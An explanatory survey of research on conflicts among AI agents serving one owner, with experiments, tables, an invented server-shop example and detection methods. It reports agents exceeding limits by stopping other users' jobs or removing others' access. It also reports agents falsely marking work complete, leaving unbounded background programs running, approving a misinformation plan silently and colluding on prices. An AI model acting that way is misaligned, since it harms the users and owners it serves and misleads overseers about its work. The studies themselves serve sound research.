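Agents running GPT-5.6 or Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times a night. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times a night, and Opus 5 agents never did. Another AI model judged whether users had consented, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against human ones.

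Nights with such interference usually scored higher than other nights in the same scenario. Stopping a minor job can leave enough tokens to finish an important one, so the laboratory may benefit from interference that the researcher would complain about. The comparison doesn't prove that the interference caused the higher scores, but it gives an owner who counts conflicts a reason to also measure how much harm they do.

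In a related test with a merge queue, four developers wanted their changes in the next release, but there wasn't time for all of them. Separate agents achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for a coordinator. The order the separate agents settled on often had little to do with the value of the changes. When the researchers gave every agent the release manager's priorities and named a leader that dropped the last change from the queue, the teams reached 97%. The Opus 5 agents did about as well without the leader. The agents seem to have mainly lacked the owner's ranking, which none of the four developers had reason to supply.

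Late messages also caused problems in a third setting, where personal assistants put together a group order or booking and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent placing the order was sent this request in at least 94% of cases, but had seen it by the time it ordered in only 47% to 67%. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, while just rerunning them fixed about 45%.

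More communication didn't always help separate agents. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, Opus 5 agents that couldn't message each other directly succeeded for 81% of urgent patients, compared with 70% for agents that could. Both groups could read shared patient notes. Stricter booking instructions raised the result for agents that could message each other to 95%, above the 84% that a single coordinator had achieved without such instructions. A coordinator's result is therefore a useful comparison, but not an upper limit for separate agents.

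### Rules that belong to no single agent

Agents can also fail their owner while working toward the same goal. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with groups in which each agent had a role. Ten of the 12 tasks involved a consultancy writing a proposal for a client, such as a bank that wanted higher profits from loans, and each of these tasks was based on a case in which a US agency had taken action against a company. The other two involved a software team writing a program.

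Two AI graders scored the proposals on a scale of 1 to 7, later converted to 0 to 1. One used criteria from business-case competitions, such as savings and practicality. The other used eight criteria, including dignity and freedom from discrimination, from the published rules that Anthropic trains its models to follow.

The software tasks needed no grader. One program recommended news articles. Its business score depended on how many views the articles received, and its ethics score depended on how many of them were false. The researchers had given false articles more views on average, so the two goals conflicted. The other program decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its business score depended on costs, and its ethics score depended on how many cases it missed.

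The next table shows the organization's score minus the single agent's, first for Opus 4.1 and then for the newer Opus 4.5.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Single agents sometimes refused to write a proposal, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score and a poor business score. Excluding refusals only reduced the ethics gap for Opus 4.1 from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original scale. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found the organizations' proposals less ethical, rating them 0.38 on average, compared with 0.72 for those by single agents.

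Shen and colleagues traced much of the gap to how the manager divided the work. An agent that received the whole problem considered the ethical side, but one that received only the financial forecast usually didn't unless its instructions mentioned ethics. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of the 50 teams relied on the language model alone.

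Some agents in the consultancies raised concerns by email. Others ignored these emails and left the objectors off later ones. In a software team, one agent planned to maximize misinformation and asked another to approve the plan. The second agent had written a more balanced version, but it approved the plan without mentioning the difference.

Most of this falls outside the definition of a conflict, because the agents weren't undoing or blocking each other's work. It is closer to the forwarding loop in telephone networks, where no single developer was responsible for a requirement on the whole system. Similarly, an ethical limit on the whole proposal can be lost if the manager doesn't include it in anyone's task.

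The results for Opus 4.5 make it hard to say how common the problem is now. The gap nearly vanished in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but was as large as before in the news task. GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gap, partly because its single agents already had low ethics scores. GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format, so its organizations did worse at business than its single agents.

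### A company that misled itself

Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, an essay by Rohit Krishnan, describes a simulated company in which facts got lost rather than rules. The company, Helios Field Services, had five agents with separate roles, including finance, engineering and operations. An outage hit an important customer. A timer in the billing system recorded how long it lasted, because a long enough outage should have led to a review and a credit for the customer. The explanation changed as it passed from one agent to the next:

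1. Finance blamed the timing of a release and left out the decision to hold back an approval, which was the real cause.
2. Engineering read this and wrote about the order of the releases, without any trace of the decision.
3. Operations read engineering's version and changed the work order to "monitoring".

In the fifth round, all five agents received the decisive evidence, but they kept to the earlier account. The timer in the billing system ended up stopped, even though the outage had lasted long enough for the review. A single agent that went through the same events didn't make this mistake.

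Krishnan tried several set-ups before one produced the effect, and he gives no failure rate. The agents stayed accurate when the test looked like an invitation to lie, when strong evidence appeared early, or when the instructions told them to revise outdated explanations. A memo that every role could read also kept their account accurate in several attempts. The simulation shows that such a failure is possible, and the attempts that didn't produce it suggest that fairly ordinary precautions can prevent it.

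Companies that sell software for agents often use similar examples. In VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026), a sponsored article, an executive at Cisco's Outshift division imagines sales, engineering, product, finance and legal agents trying to close a deal together. He predicts that each agent will pursue what its own department rewards and that the company won't get the result it wants. His scenario is plausible and resembles the earlier example of the discount and stock programs, but it is a thought experiment.

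The article also cites a Berkeley study for the claim that misaligned goals account for roughly a third of the agent failures examined. Paliskara and colleagues group that study with evaluations that mostly concern agents with a shared goal. A company therefore can't use it to estimate how often its sales agent and its legal agent will work against each other.

### Two weeks with few restrictions

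Most of these tests lasted hours and took place in simulations. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues instead ran six agents in a laboratory in February 2026, with email, a chat service and lasting memory. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Most of the resulting cases involve outsiders who tricked an agent, but in one, agents wasted their owner's resources.

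Ash and Flux, two agents with the same owner, seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, so the owner shut Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. Switching off one system is a useful test for a conflict, but here it suggested the wrong cause, because the exchange would also have ended if the person had stopped writing.

The researchers then tried to create a real loop by telling Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. The exchange went on for about an hour and grew into a plan for coordinating agents, until the two agents ended it themselves. They were following instructions that called for an endless conversation, so the exchange doesn't show that they would start a loop on their own.

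A researcher asked an agent named Ash to write the time of its latest check into a file and to watch whether the file went out of date. Ash set up one background program to keep updating the file and another to keep monitoring it, then reported that the job was complete. Neither program had a stopping condition, so Ash had turned a short request into permanent work for its owner's machine. When the researcher asked about doing this for ten files, Ash listed wasted resources among the dangers but left both programs running.

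Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure and didn't try to estimate how often failures happen. They also gave the agents unrestricted use of the command line and let several people use the same agent, which the software's makers advise against. People started most of the agents' actions, so the agents worked independently for much less than the two weeks they were running.

### What the tests leave out

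The main experiments filled each group with copies of one model, but a company may buy one agent from Anthropic and another from OpenAI. Mixed groups could do better, because different models might not all flood a queue in the same way. They could also do worse, because an agent that never touches other users' jobs could lose its whole budget to one that often does. The separate results for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 make this a reasonable worry, but they can't show how the two would respond to each other.

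These tests were also short. The three migrations lasted four hours and the game took 12, while an office assistant may run for months. Slow conflicts, like the one between the Kubernetes autoscalers, might not appear in that time. Agents with lasting memory could also learn to work around each other, or keep acting on a wrong belief about what another agent is doing. *Agents of Chaos* covers two weeks, but it doesn't settle whether these things happen, because the researchers kept interrupting the agents with new attacks.

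The tests often gave agents unusually broad permissions. Agents in the migration experiment could remove each other's access to a machine, and any agent with a share of the token budget could stop anyone's job. Few companies would give such powers to an employee who only needed to translate a program. Narrower permissions would prevent most of the lockouts, but three agents that can each install a new version could still keep replacing one another's work. In a normal workplace, an employee might well ask why a program had changed language twice in one afternoon.

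## What do the older cases predict for organizations running many AI agents?

The agent experiments lasted hours or days, but telephone companies, building owners and trading firms have dealt with conflicting systems for decades. Their experience suggests six predictions about organizations that run many agents for months. Each could prove false, and the agent experiments already provide evidence on most of them.

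Few organizations are in that position yet. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Reid and colleagues found that firms in mid-2026 mostly used agents to help employees with code, research or scheduling, or gave them narrow jobs such as answering customers' questions. The customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time, so conflict was unlikely. But some projects already use many agents at once. The Decoder also reports that 64 copies of Anthropic's Fable 5 did most of the work of rewriting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, and wrote more than a million lines of code in 11 days.

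### Agents that each work correctly will conflict

Call waiting and call forwarding each passed their own tests but still clashed when a call reached a busy line. If AI agents conflict in the same way, organizations will find conflicts they can't trace to a mistake by any one agent. This prediction is wrong if nearly all the conflicts turn out to be caused by a faulty agent.

The agents with three target languages support this, since each was following its instructions when it first replaced another's program. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents add compatible features to the same program. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that wrote both features.

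Many of these failures involved mistakes, however. Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed attempts and attributed 42% to agents that ignored what their partner had clearly told them, 32% to agents that didn't do what they had promised, and 26% to poor communication. An owner who finds two agents in conflict therefore can't assume that both are correct, even though correct agents can conflict.

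### Shared variables will matter more than the number of agents

Two thermostats work against each other only if they control the same air. Filters that screened telephone features for conflicts could discard most combinations for a similar reason. The number of conflicts among agents should therefore depend mainly on how many of them act on the same things. This prediction is wrong if conflicts multiply even among agents that share nothing.

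Fifty agents make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. Suppose a firm lists what each of its 50 agents can change, and no agent belongs to more than one group:

| What the agents change | Agents | Pairs that share it |
|---|---|---|
| The price list | 8 | 28 |
| The rented servers | 6 | 15 |
| Customer records | 5 | 10 |
| The office calendar | 4 | 6 |
| Only their own files | 27 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 59 |

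Only 59 pairs, less than 5% of the total, can change the same thing. Ten more agents with private files would raise the total to 1,770 but leave the 59 unchanged, while one new agent that could change all four shared things would add 23 to the 59. This count leaves out pairs in which one agent reads what another changes, as happened with the two Kubernetes autoscalers, so the real figure would be somewhat higher.

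Cursor, which makes software for programming with AI, has published figures from very large teams of agents. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how Cursor's agents rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. One run produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts in about two hours. (A merge conflict occurs when two people or agents change the same part of a file and software can't combine the changes.) About 11% of the conflicts were in a single file, which 1,173 agents had edited.

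Cursor then redesigned the system so that only one planning agent made each design decision and agents split up files that had grown too large. With the same model, the new version had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, and the file with the most conflicts had 47. But the agents in the new version also saved changes about 70 times less often, which by itself would have prevented many conflicts.

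The number of agents sharing the same code still matters. When Khatua and colleagues increased the team size on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Based on the two-agent result, success would have fallen to 57% and 47% if each agent independently had the same chance of spoiling the result, and to 32% and 10% if each pair of agents did. The measured results lie between these, so adding an agent reduced success more than one more source of errors would explain. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for teams of embodied agents such as robots, success fell much less, from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four.

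### Results can look normal while costs rise

The heater and cooler that worked against each other used three times the necessary heat, but the room stayed at a steady 20 °C, so its temperature didn't reveal the conflict. Similarly, an owner who checks only the finished work of a team of agents will probably miss some conflicts between them. This prediction is wrong if conflicts that waste resources always produce bad results too.

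In one pair of runs from Cursor's SQLite project, for example, the old and new versions of the system both eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. The tests only check whether the database gives the right answers. A company that had to maintain the old version's program would have about six and a half times as much code to read.

Teams can also lose time without an obvious failure. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents 20 small programming jobs. When the agents chose their own jobs, the median speedup was 0.88, so work that takes one agent an hour would take a typical team about 68 minutes. Larger teams used more tokens but weren't faster.

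Still, many conflicts are easy to see. Three quarters of the pairs of agents in CooperBench failed, and anyone who ran the tests on the combined code would have seen the failures.

### Each agent will report success

When a firm's trading programs traded with each other, each program's records showed a successful trade. Similarly, when an organization's agents work against each other, their separate reports should not reveal the conflict. This prediction is wrong if agents usually notice the conflict and mention it.

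In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, Muku (2026) tested a case where agents can't easily notice that their changes are incompatible. One agent changes how a program stores invoices, so that an "amount" of 12.50 dollars becomes an "amountCents" of 1250. Another agent, working on a separate copy, writes code that adds up the amounts under the old name. Each agent's code works in its own copy, and the two files merge without a conflict, but the combined program can't calculate the total. With no coordination, Opus 4.8 agents failed in all 15 attempts. A vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file didn't help.

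Agents can also falsely report success, which a thermostat can't do. In one CooperBench task, an agent promised to add a check at a particular place in the code and later marked it complete. The other agent relied on the check, but it was missing from the merged program.

The experiment with three languages partly contradicts the prediction. Its agents quickly discovered that something was replacing their programs, and some left notes about it. An agent is likely to notice when its own work disappears, but less likely to notice when a change elsewhere makes that work useless.

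### Adding an agent to settle conflicts will cause some new ones

Telephone engineers could stop forwarded calls from evading a block if they applied the forwarding before checking for blocks, but this also blocked calls that other subscribers wanted. Agents added to settle conflicts between other agents will probably have side effects too. This prediction is wrong if owners can freely add such agents without ever having to remove or restrict one.

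Cursor had to remove an "integrator" agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that it caused more bottlenecks than it solved, and that the other agents could already handle conflicts themselves.

The later SQLite project is evidence on the other side. With many more changes per second, the agents that wrote the code resolved conflicts badly, either overwriting the other agent's change or discarding their own. Lin reports that Cursor so added a neutral agent whose only job was to resolve merge conflicts. The new system worked well, though Cursor made many other improvements at the same time. An agent with a job this narrow may be safer than one that also judges the other agents' work, but one company's experience isn't enough to establish that.

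### Owners will want some opposition and must say which

Trading firms keep some strategies apart on purpose, even though the strategies' orders sometimes cancel each other out. Telephone engineers found that identical forwarding settings could be right for one subscriber and wrong for another. Owners of AI agents will therefore probably have to state which disagreements between their agents they want. This prediction fails if agents can reliably work out what their owner wants without being told.

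The evidence so far favors the prediction. The agents with different target languages mistook an accidental contradiction for deliberate sabotage, and teams competing for places in a software release did much better once they had the release manager's priorities. But neither experiment compared agents that knew their opposition was deliberate with agents that had to guess, so the main claim remains untested.

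### An illustration with three agents

In this invented example, an online shop rents 30 servers at 50 cents an hour each. Twenty are busy and ten are spare. Its cost-cutting agent shuts down any server that has been idle for half an hour. Its reliability agent keeps ten spares running in case of a rush. Its security agent looks for suspicious activity and can block accounts.

| Time | Cost-cutting agent | Reliability agent | Security agent |
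|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Sees ten idle servers, shuts them down and records a saving of $5 | Still has ten spares according to its last check | Sees an ordinary shutdown |
| 9:05 | Sees ten new servers, not yet idle for long enough | Sees no spares, starts ten and reports the problem solved | Sees an ordinary start |
| 9:35 | Sees ten idle servers and shuts them down | Will see the loss at its next check, at 9:40 | Sees the same servers stop again |
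| 16:00 | Shuts down the spares for the 13th time and has now recorded savings of $65 | Has replaced the spares 12 times and suspects faulty equipment | Sees servers stopping and starting all day without a reason, suspects an intruder and blocks the account that starts them |
| 16:05 | Sees only busy servers | Sees no spares, finds its account blocked and tries an emergency account | Sees the "intruder" return under another name and blocks that account too |
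| 18:00 | Sees no waste at all | Sees customers' orders failing but can't start a server | Reports that it has stopped an attack |

Suppose the provider charges for at least an hour each time a server starts. By 16:00, the 12 restarts have cost $60, while leaving the ten spares on for seven hours would have cost $35. The cost-cutting agent has added $25 to the bill while reporting $65 in savings.

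Two thermostats would have repeated the morning's cycle indefinitely. With the agents, the waste turns into a failure because the security agent has to explain the activity and picks a plausible but wrong explanation. The reliability agent then tries another account, which makes that explanation look more convincing.

Giving every agent the others' instructions would solve only part of the problem. The security agent would have no reason to suspect an intruder, but the other two would still disagree about whether ten spare servers are worth $5 an hour, which is for the shop to decide. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the same situation among people, in which one manager keeps dismissing staff to cut costs while another keeps hiring to raise output. The paper calls this horizontal misalignment because both managers serve the same company and neither is above the other.

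### How agents differ from thermostats and telephone features

Agents form beliefs about why something is happening, and these beliefs can make a conflict worse. *MPAC* (2026), a proposal for coordinating agents that belong to different parties, says that agents with a single owner can assume the others are correct and well-intentioned. Anthropic's agents assumed the opposite. But a correct belief can end a conflict, as it did when agents realized that the others simply had different instructions.

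Agents can also be too trusting. In another test, Anthropic had an agent choose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which gave false reports at a fixed rate. At the highest rate of false reports, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Making agents more suspicious in general would help with false reports but would probably make conflicts between agents with the same owner more common.

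Agents can find new ways to reach a goal, which makes conflicts more likely and more severe. A thermostat can only open or close its valve, so an engineer can list everything it affects. An agent that can't install its program may change another agent's permissions instead, and the two then share a variable that nobody had listed. This flexibility sometimes helps, as when newer models avoided collisions by staying out of each other's files.

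Agents can also talk and make agreements, which should make conflicts rarer. In CooperBench, 29.4% of pairs had merge conflicts when an agent sent a plan in its first message, compared with 51.5% of other pairs. But being able to send messages didn't significantly raise the success rate. The agents agreed on which lines each would edit but often didn't agree on what the code should do. Even when agents agree, the deal may not suit their owner, as with the agents that dropped their users' instructions after losing a contest.

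Many agents run the same model, so they tend to make the same choice. This makes conflicts more likely when they need to do different things, such as use a queue at different times, and less likely when they need to do the same thing, such as store dates in one format. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players do better overall if they all cooperate than if they all betray each other, the agents all betrayed each other at the same moment.

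Copies of one model can still divide up work if they have a way to organize it. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions and a shared forum, and had them look for security flaws in 15 programs. The agents learned to specialize in different kinds of flaw.

### Will better models cooperate?

Some of these problems may disappear as models improve. Nearly all Mythos 5 runs in the three-language experiment ended in a truce, and Opus 5 agents never stopped other users' jobs without consent. A stronger model might also infer from the servers' behavior that a cost-cutting program was running, and ask about it before blocking an account.

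But a better model still can't use information it hasn't been given. Muku's planning program compared the agents' tasks before they started, gave the second agent the new name for invoice amounts, and set the order for merging the code. With this help, Opus 4.8 succeeded in all 15 attempts and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in three of five. Without it, Opus did no better than Haiku. The program relied on accurate lists of the files each task would affect. It also provided information, assigned files and ordered the work all at once, so the test doesn't show how much each helped.

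Better models may also reduce the benefit of using a team. In *TeamBench* (2026), which divides tasks among agents with separate roles, the team scored 20 percentage points higher than a single agent when both used Sonnet 4.6, but only 2.2 points higher when both used the stronger Opus 4.7. If one agent can do the whole job, the owner can avoid conflict by using only that agent. That doesn't help when the agents belong to different departments, or when no program could satisfy all the instructions.

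### Would an orchestrator remove the problem?

An orchestrator could have given the shop's three agents a single policy on spare servers. When Mieczkowski and colleagues assigned the 20 jobs centrally in advance, the median speedup rose from 0.88 to 1.36 and the median number of failed tests fell from 19 to 4. However, the jobs and their dependencies were known beforehand, so this is evidence for the value of a clear division of work more than for the skill of an orchestrating agent.

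Cursor's experience supports the same conclusion. Lin reports that 20 agents with equal status got about as much done as two or three, because they claimed tasks through a shared file and spent most of their time waiting for access to it. Separating planners from workers let Cursor run hundreds of agents on one project.

With many planners, conflicts can move from the agents they direct to the planners themselves. This happened in the SQLite project, where some planners designed the same component without realizing it, while others knew about each other and kept reversing each other's changes. Cursor had the planners record decisions in shared documents and used another agent to reconcile contradictions.

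Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team on six sets of tasks. All had the same instructions and tools, and similar computing budgets. An orchestrator directed the other agents in centralized teams, while agents in decentralized teams communicated directly with each other. The table shows the change in score relative to a single agent on five of the six sets.

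| Task | Centralized team | Decentralized team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Repairing software | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in a crafting game | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The financial task divides into parts, such as news, company filings and operations, that agents can study at the same time. In the crafting game, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three turns, while a centralized team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents and used up its budget on messages.

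Small differences in such tables may mean little. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) could not rule out differences of up to about 15 percentage points between set-ups that should perform alike. The results for finance and crafting are well outside that range. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), which tested mixtures of central and decentralized control, also found that the best arrangement depended on the task.

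An orchestrator can also spread its own mistakes. In a robot experiment in *DynaHMRC* (2026), a central planner misjudged how much of the work was complete, and all the robots stood idle. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that an orchestrator lacks some of the information its agents have and can't always check their work easily. If the shop's security agent reported an attack that wasn't happening, an orchestrator might have to investigate the servers itself to find out.

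The most practical limit is that an orchestrator controls only the agents connected to it, and Reid and colleagues found that firms rarely connect their agents. An orchestrator for the sales department's agents would not control an accounting agent that edits the same price list.

### When is opposition healthy?

Owners often benefit when one agent tries to find fault with another's work. In the SQLite project, Cursor used several reviewing agents and gave them different information and sometimes different models. No reviewer caught everything, but together they caught more, and Lin suspects this did much to keep the quality high. Checking was also much cheaper than the work itself.

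Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, compared ten ways of organizing a team of agents, including two based on opposition. One was adversarial testing. In the other, competing teams built the same application and the system picked a winner. These are the best scores out of 100 on a messaging application, after up to three rounds of feedback:

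| Arrangement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek v4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group builds its own features | 97 | 91 | 83 | 73 |
| A project manager oversees the work | 94 | 86 | 81 | 82 |
| Adversarial testing | 86 | 96 | 70 | 92 |
| Competing teams | 77 | 89 | 77 | 86 |

Adversarial testing was the best of the ten arrangements for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 but the second worst for DeepSeek v4 Pro. Competing teams never came first. Ren and colleagues conclude from all ten of their projects that heavy oversight by a manager lowers quality, but on this application it was the second-best arrangement for Opus 4.8 and the worst for GPT-5.5. Because the rankings vary this much between models, an owner would have to test an arrangement with its own agents.

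Reviewers also fail in predictable ways. Shen and colleagues added simple reviews to their simulated companies, but this didn't close the gap in ethics scores between the companies and single agents. A reviewer that runs the same model as the agent it checks may approve the mistakes it would have made itself.

Useful opposition usually ends, as when a reviewer rejects a change, the programmer fixes it, and the reviewer approves it. The cost-cutting and reliability agents have no such procedure for settling their disagreement, so they can oppose each other all day without improving anything. The shop could keep both points of view by having the cost-cutting agent propose a number of spare servers each week, the reliability agent object if it has evidence, and a manager decide.

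Agents can also cooperate when their owner needs them to oppose each other. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and even without one they matched each other's prices to the penny. A company that asks several of its agents for independent estimates of a project's cost could have the same problem. If the agents can read each other's figures, five matching estimates may contain no more information than one.

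## Which detection methods carry over to AI agents?

The online shop with 30 servers could have found the conflict between its three agents before installing them, by comparing their instructions, or on the first morning, by noticing that ten servers kept stopping and starting. Engineers in the older fields used both kinds of method. Whether a method works for AI agents depends on whether they supply the information it requires.

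| Method | What it requires | Do agents supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | A short list of what each system changes | Only if their permissions are narrow |
| Formal checking | Rules in exact notation | For permissions and many written policies, but rarely for goals |
| Testing in combination | Similar behavior each time | Partly, so each test needs many runs |
| Run-time detection | A record of every action | Changes are easy to record, but many reads escape |
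| Common identifiers | Marks for the owner and the task | Not unless the owner adds them |

### Filtering five office agents

Kolberg and Magill described a telephone feature by who triggers it and by the connection before and after it acts. The same form suits office agents if any shared variable can take the place of the connection. Suppose a small company runs these five:

| Agent | Trigger | Thing changed | Before → after |
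|---|---|---|---|
| Support | A customer complains | Invoice | Due → on hold |
| Collections | An invoice is 30 days late | Customer's account | Open → blocked |
| Sales | A regular customer's account is blocked | Customer's account | Blocked → open |
| Scheduling | A customer complains | Manager's calendar | Free → booked |
| Focus | The manager's afternoon fills up | Manager's calendar | Booked → free |

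A pair deserves a closer look if both agents have the same trigger, both change the same thing, or one changes something the other's trigger depends on. Five agents make ten pairs, and four of those pairs meet at least one of these conditions.

| Flagged pair | Reason | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Collections and Sales | Both change the account | The account closes and reopens for as long as the invoice is late |
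| Scheduling and Focus | Both change the calendar | A customer gets an invitation, then a cancellation, then another invitation |
| Support and Collections | Support changes the invoice that triggers Collections | A customer loses access over an invoice that Support has put on hold |
| Support and Scheduling | Same trigger | The customer gets a hold on the invoice and a call from the manager, which is fine |

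The last pair is a false alarm that wastes a minute of somebody's time. The third depends on whether Collections counts an invoice on hold as late, which the company may never have decided.

The filter works only if the agents do what the first table describes. Suppose the Sales agent finds that Collections keeps blocking a good customer over the same invoice, so it gives the invoice a new due date. Collections then stops blocking the customer. But the new date also replaces Support's hold, and the accounting software sends another demand for the disputed money. The filter had discarded the pair of Support and Sales because they have nothing in common in the table.

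The company should therefore fill in the table from the agents' permissions instead of their job descriptions. If the Sales agent can write only to customer accounts, it can't change the due date and the original table is still correct. If Support, Collections and Sales can all write to the whole customer database, the filter has to flag every pair among them, which raises the total from four to five. If all five agents have administrator rights, the filter has to flag all ten pairs and saves no work.

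Action logs can supply information that permissions don't. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's footprint as everything it reads and writes. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. Nobody can list an agent's footprint in advance, because the agent decides what to look at as it works, so Mraz and colleagues suggest recording everything that reaches the agent through its instructions and tool calls. If the company reran its filter each week with the logged changes, the filter would flag Support and Sales, but only after the first incident.

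To detect conflicts between agents, what they read matters as much as what they write. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents working on a Kubernetes cluster. One had to repair every service running a faulty software version, and the other had to set up a trial copy of one of those services. The second agent looked up which version to copy before the first had repaired the service, and the first listed the services to repair before the trial copy existed. Both reported success, but the trial copy was running the faulty version. The agents had written to different things, so a filter that compared only their changes would have ruled out a conflict.

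Reads are also harder to record. Lyu and colleagues cite another system, S-Bus, whose log missed 74% of the agents' reads on a set of programming tasks. An agent with a command line can read a hundred files with one command, and the log may contain only the command.

Their own solution was to replace the command line with tools that declare what they read and write. When an agent needed a new tool, it asked a separate tool-building agent, which could inspect the cluster but not change it. Over 71 maintenance tasks, the tool builder made 25 tools. Agents with these tools completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with an ordinary command line, and took 20% less time. This is encouraging because the restriction could easily have made the agents worse, but the tasks came from only three applications and many were similar.

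Researchers have also used filters on written instructions. Programming agents can load "skills", folders of instructions for particular kinds of work. *SkillFusion* (2026) first selects pairs of instructions from different skills that are of the same type and apply to overlapping situations. Because this step can miss real conflicts, it then restores some discarded pairs, such as those whose type is uncertain. Between 7.8% and 19.0% of the pairs remain. *NetInspector* (2026), which checks new policies for computer networks against existing ones, skips pairs that mention nothing in common and so needs about 90% fewer calls to a language model. These figures measure the work saved, but an owner would also want to know how many conflicts the filter discarded, which Kolberg and Magill checked for their telephone features.

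### Formal checking of permissions and policies

Formal methods need exact rules, and some of a company's rules are already exact. An airline may forbid changes to its cheapest tickets, and a bank may forbid payments to unknown recipients. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies like these into rules that allow or block an agent's tool calls, and a program checks the rules for errors before they take effect. *Soteria* (2026) checks an agent's plan before the agent starts, using a program verifier to prove that every tool call meets its conditions, the plan can't get stuck, and every possible run obeys every policy.

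Both systems check one agent against a policy rather than comparing two agents. The office could still use them to prevent a conflict by adopting a policy that covers both agents, such as "no agent may block an account while one of its invoices is on hold". A checker could then stop Collections without any information about Support. But somebody has to think of the policy first, as with the requirement that would have exposed the forwarding loop in telephone networks.

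A formal check could have caught the contradiction between Anthropic's three agents. "The program is in Rust" and "the program is in Go" are precise statements about the same program, so any solver would detect that they can't both be true. Most goals are vaguer. "Keep regular customers happy", for example, has no agreed translation into logic, and whether it contradicts "block late payers" depends on the translation.

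*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) explains that written guidance depends on differences between "may", "should" and "must", and on defaults and exceptions, which formal languages tend to lose. An automatic translator is likely to get these wrong, and translating a long document by hand takes experts a great deal of time.

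### Finding contradictions in ordinary language

Xie and colleagues left the text in English and used a language model to check it for contradictions. They tested this on OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Its 405 rules make 81,810 pairs, so they sorted related rules of equal authority into 32 groups. For each contradiction it reported, the model had to describe a specific situation, explain why both rules applied, and show that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict.

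| Method | Contradictions reported | Confirmed by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 |
| Whole document given to a programming agent | 9 | 0 |
| Groups of related rules, without the extra requirements | 221 | 3 |
| Groups of related rules, with the extra requirements | 13 | 5 |

In one confirmed case, a user asks a model to add comments to broken code and return only the code. One rule requires the model to leave the rest of the text unchanged, and another requires it to produce code that runs. Neither rule looks wrong until a request like this one makes them conflict.

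The method is good enough to help a person who reviews instructions, since someone can reasonably spend an afternoon reading 13 reports to find five real problems, but not 221 to find three. Nobody knows how many contradictions the document contains, so the number the method missed is also unknown.

Other tests used documents with known contradictions. In *ConInstruct* (2025), models had to say whether an instruction contradicted itself. The two best models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had F1 scores of 91.5% and 87.3%. The F1 score combines the share of real conflicts found with the share of alarms that were correct. Conflicts between requirements of different kinds were harder to find. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% when both requirements were of one kind, such as two length limits, but 74.6% when the kinds differed. Conflicts may therefore be harder to detect in a company whose sales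 and security agents have instructions about different subjects.

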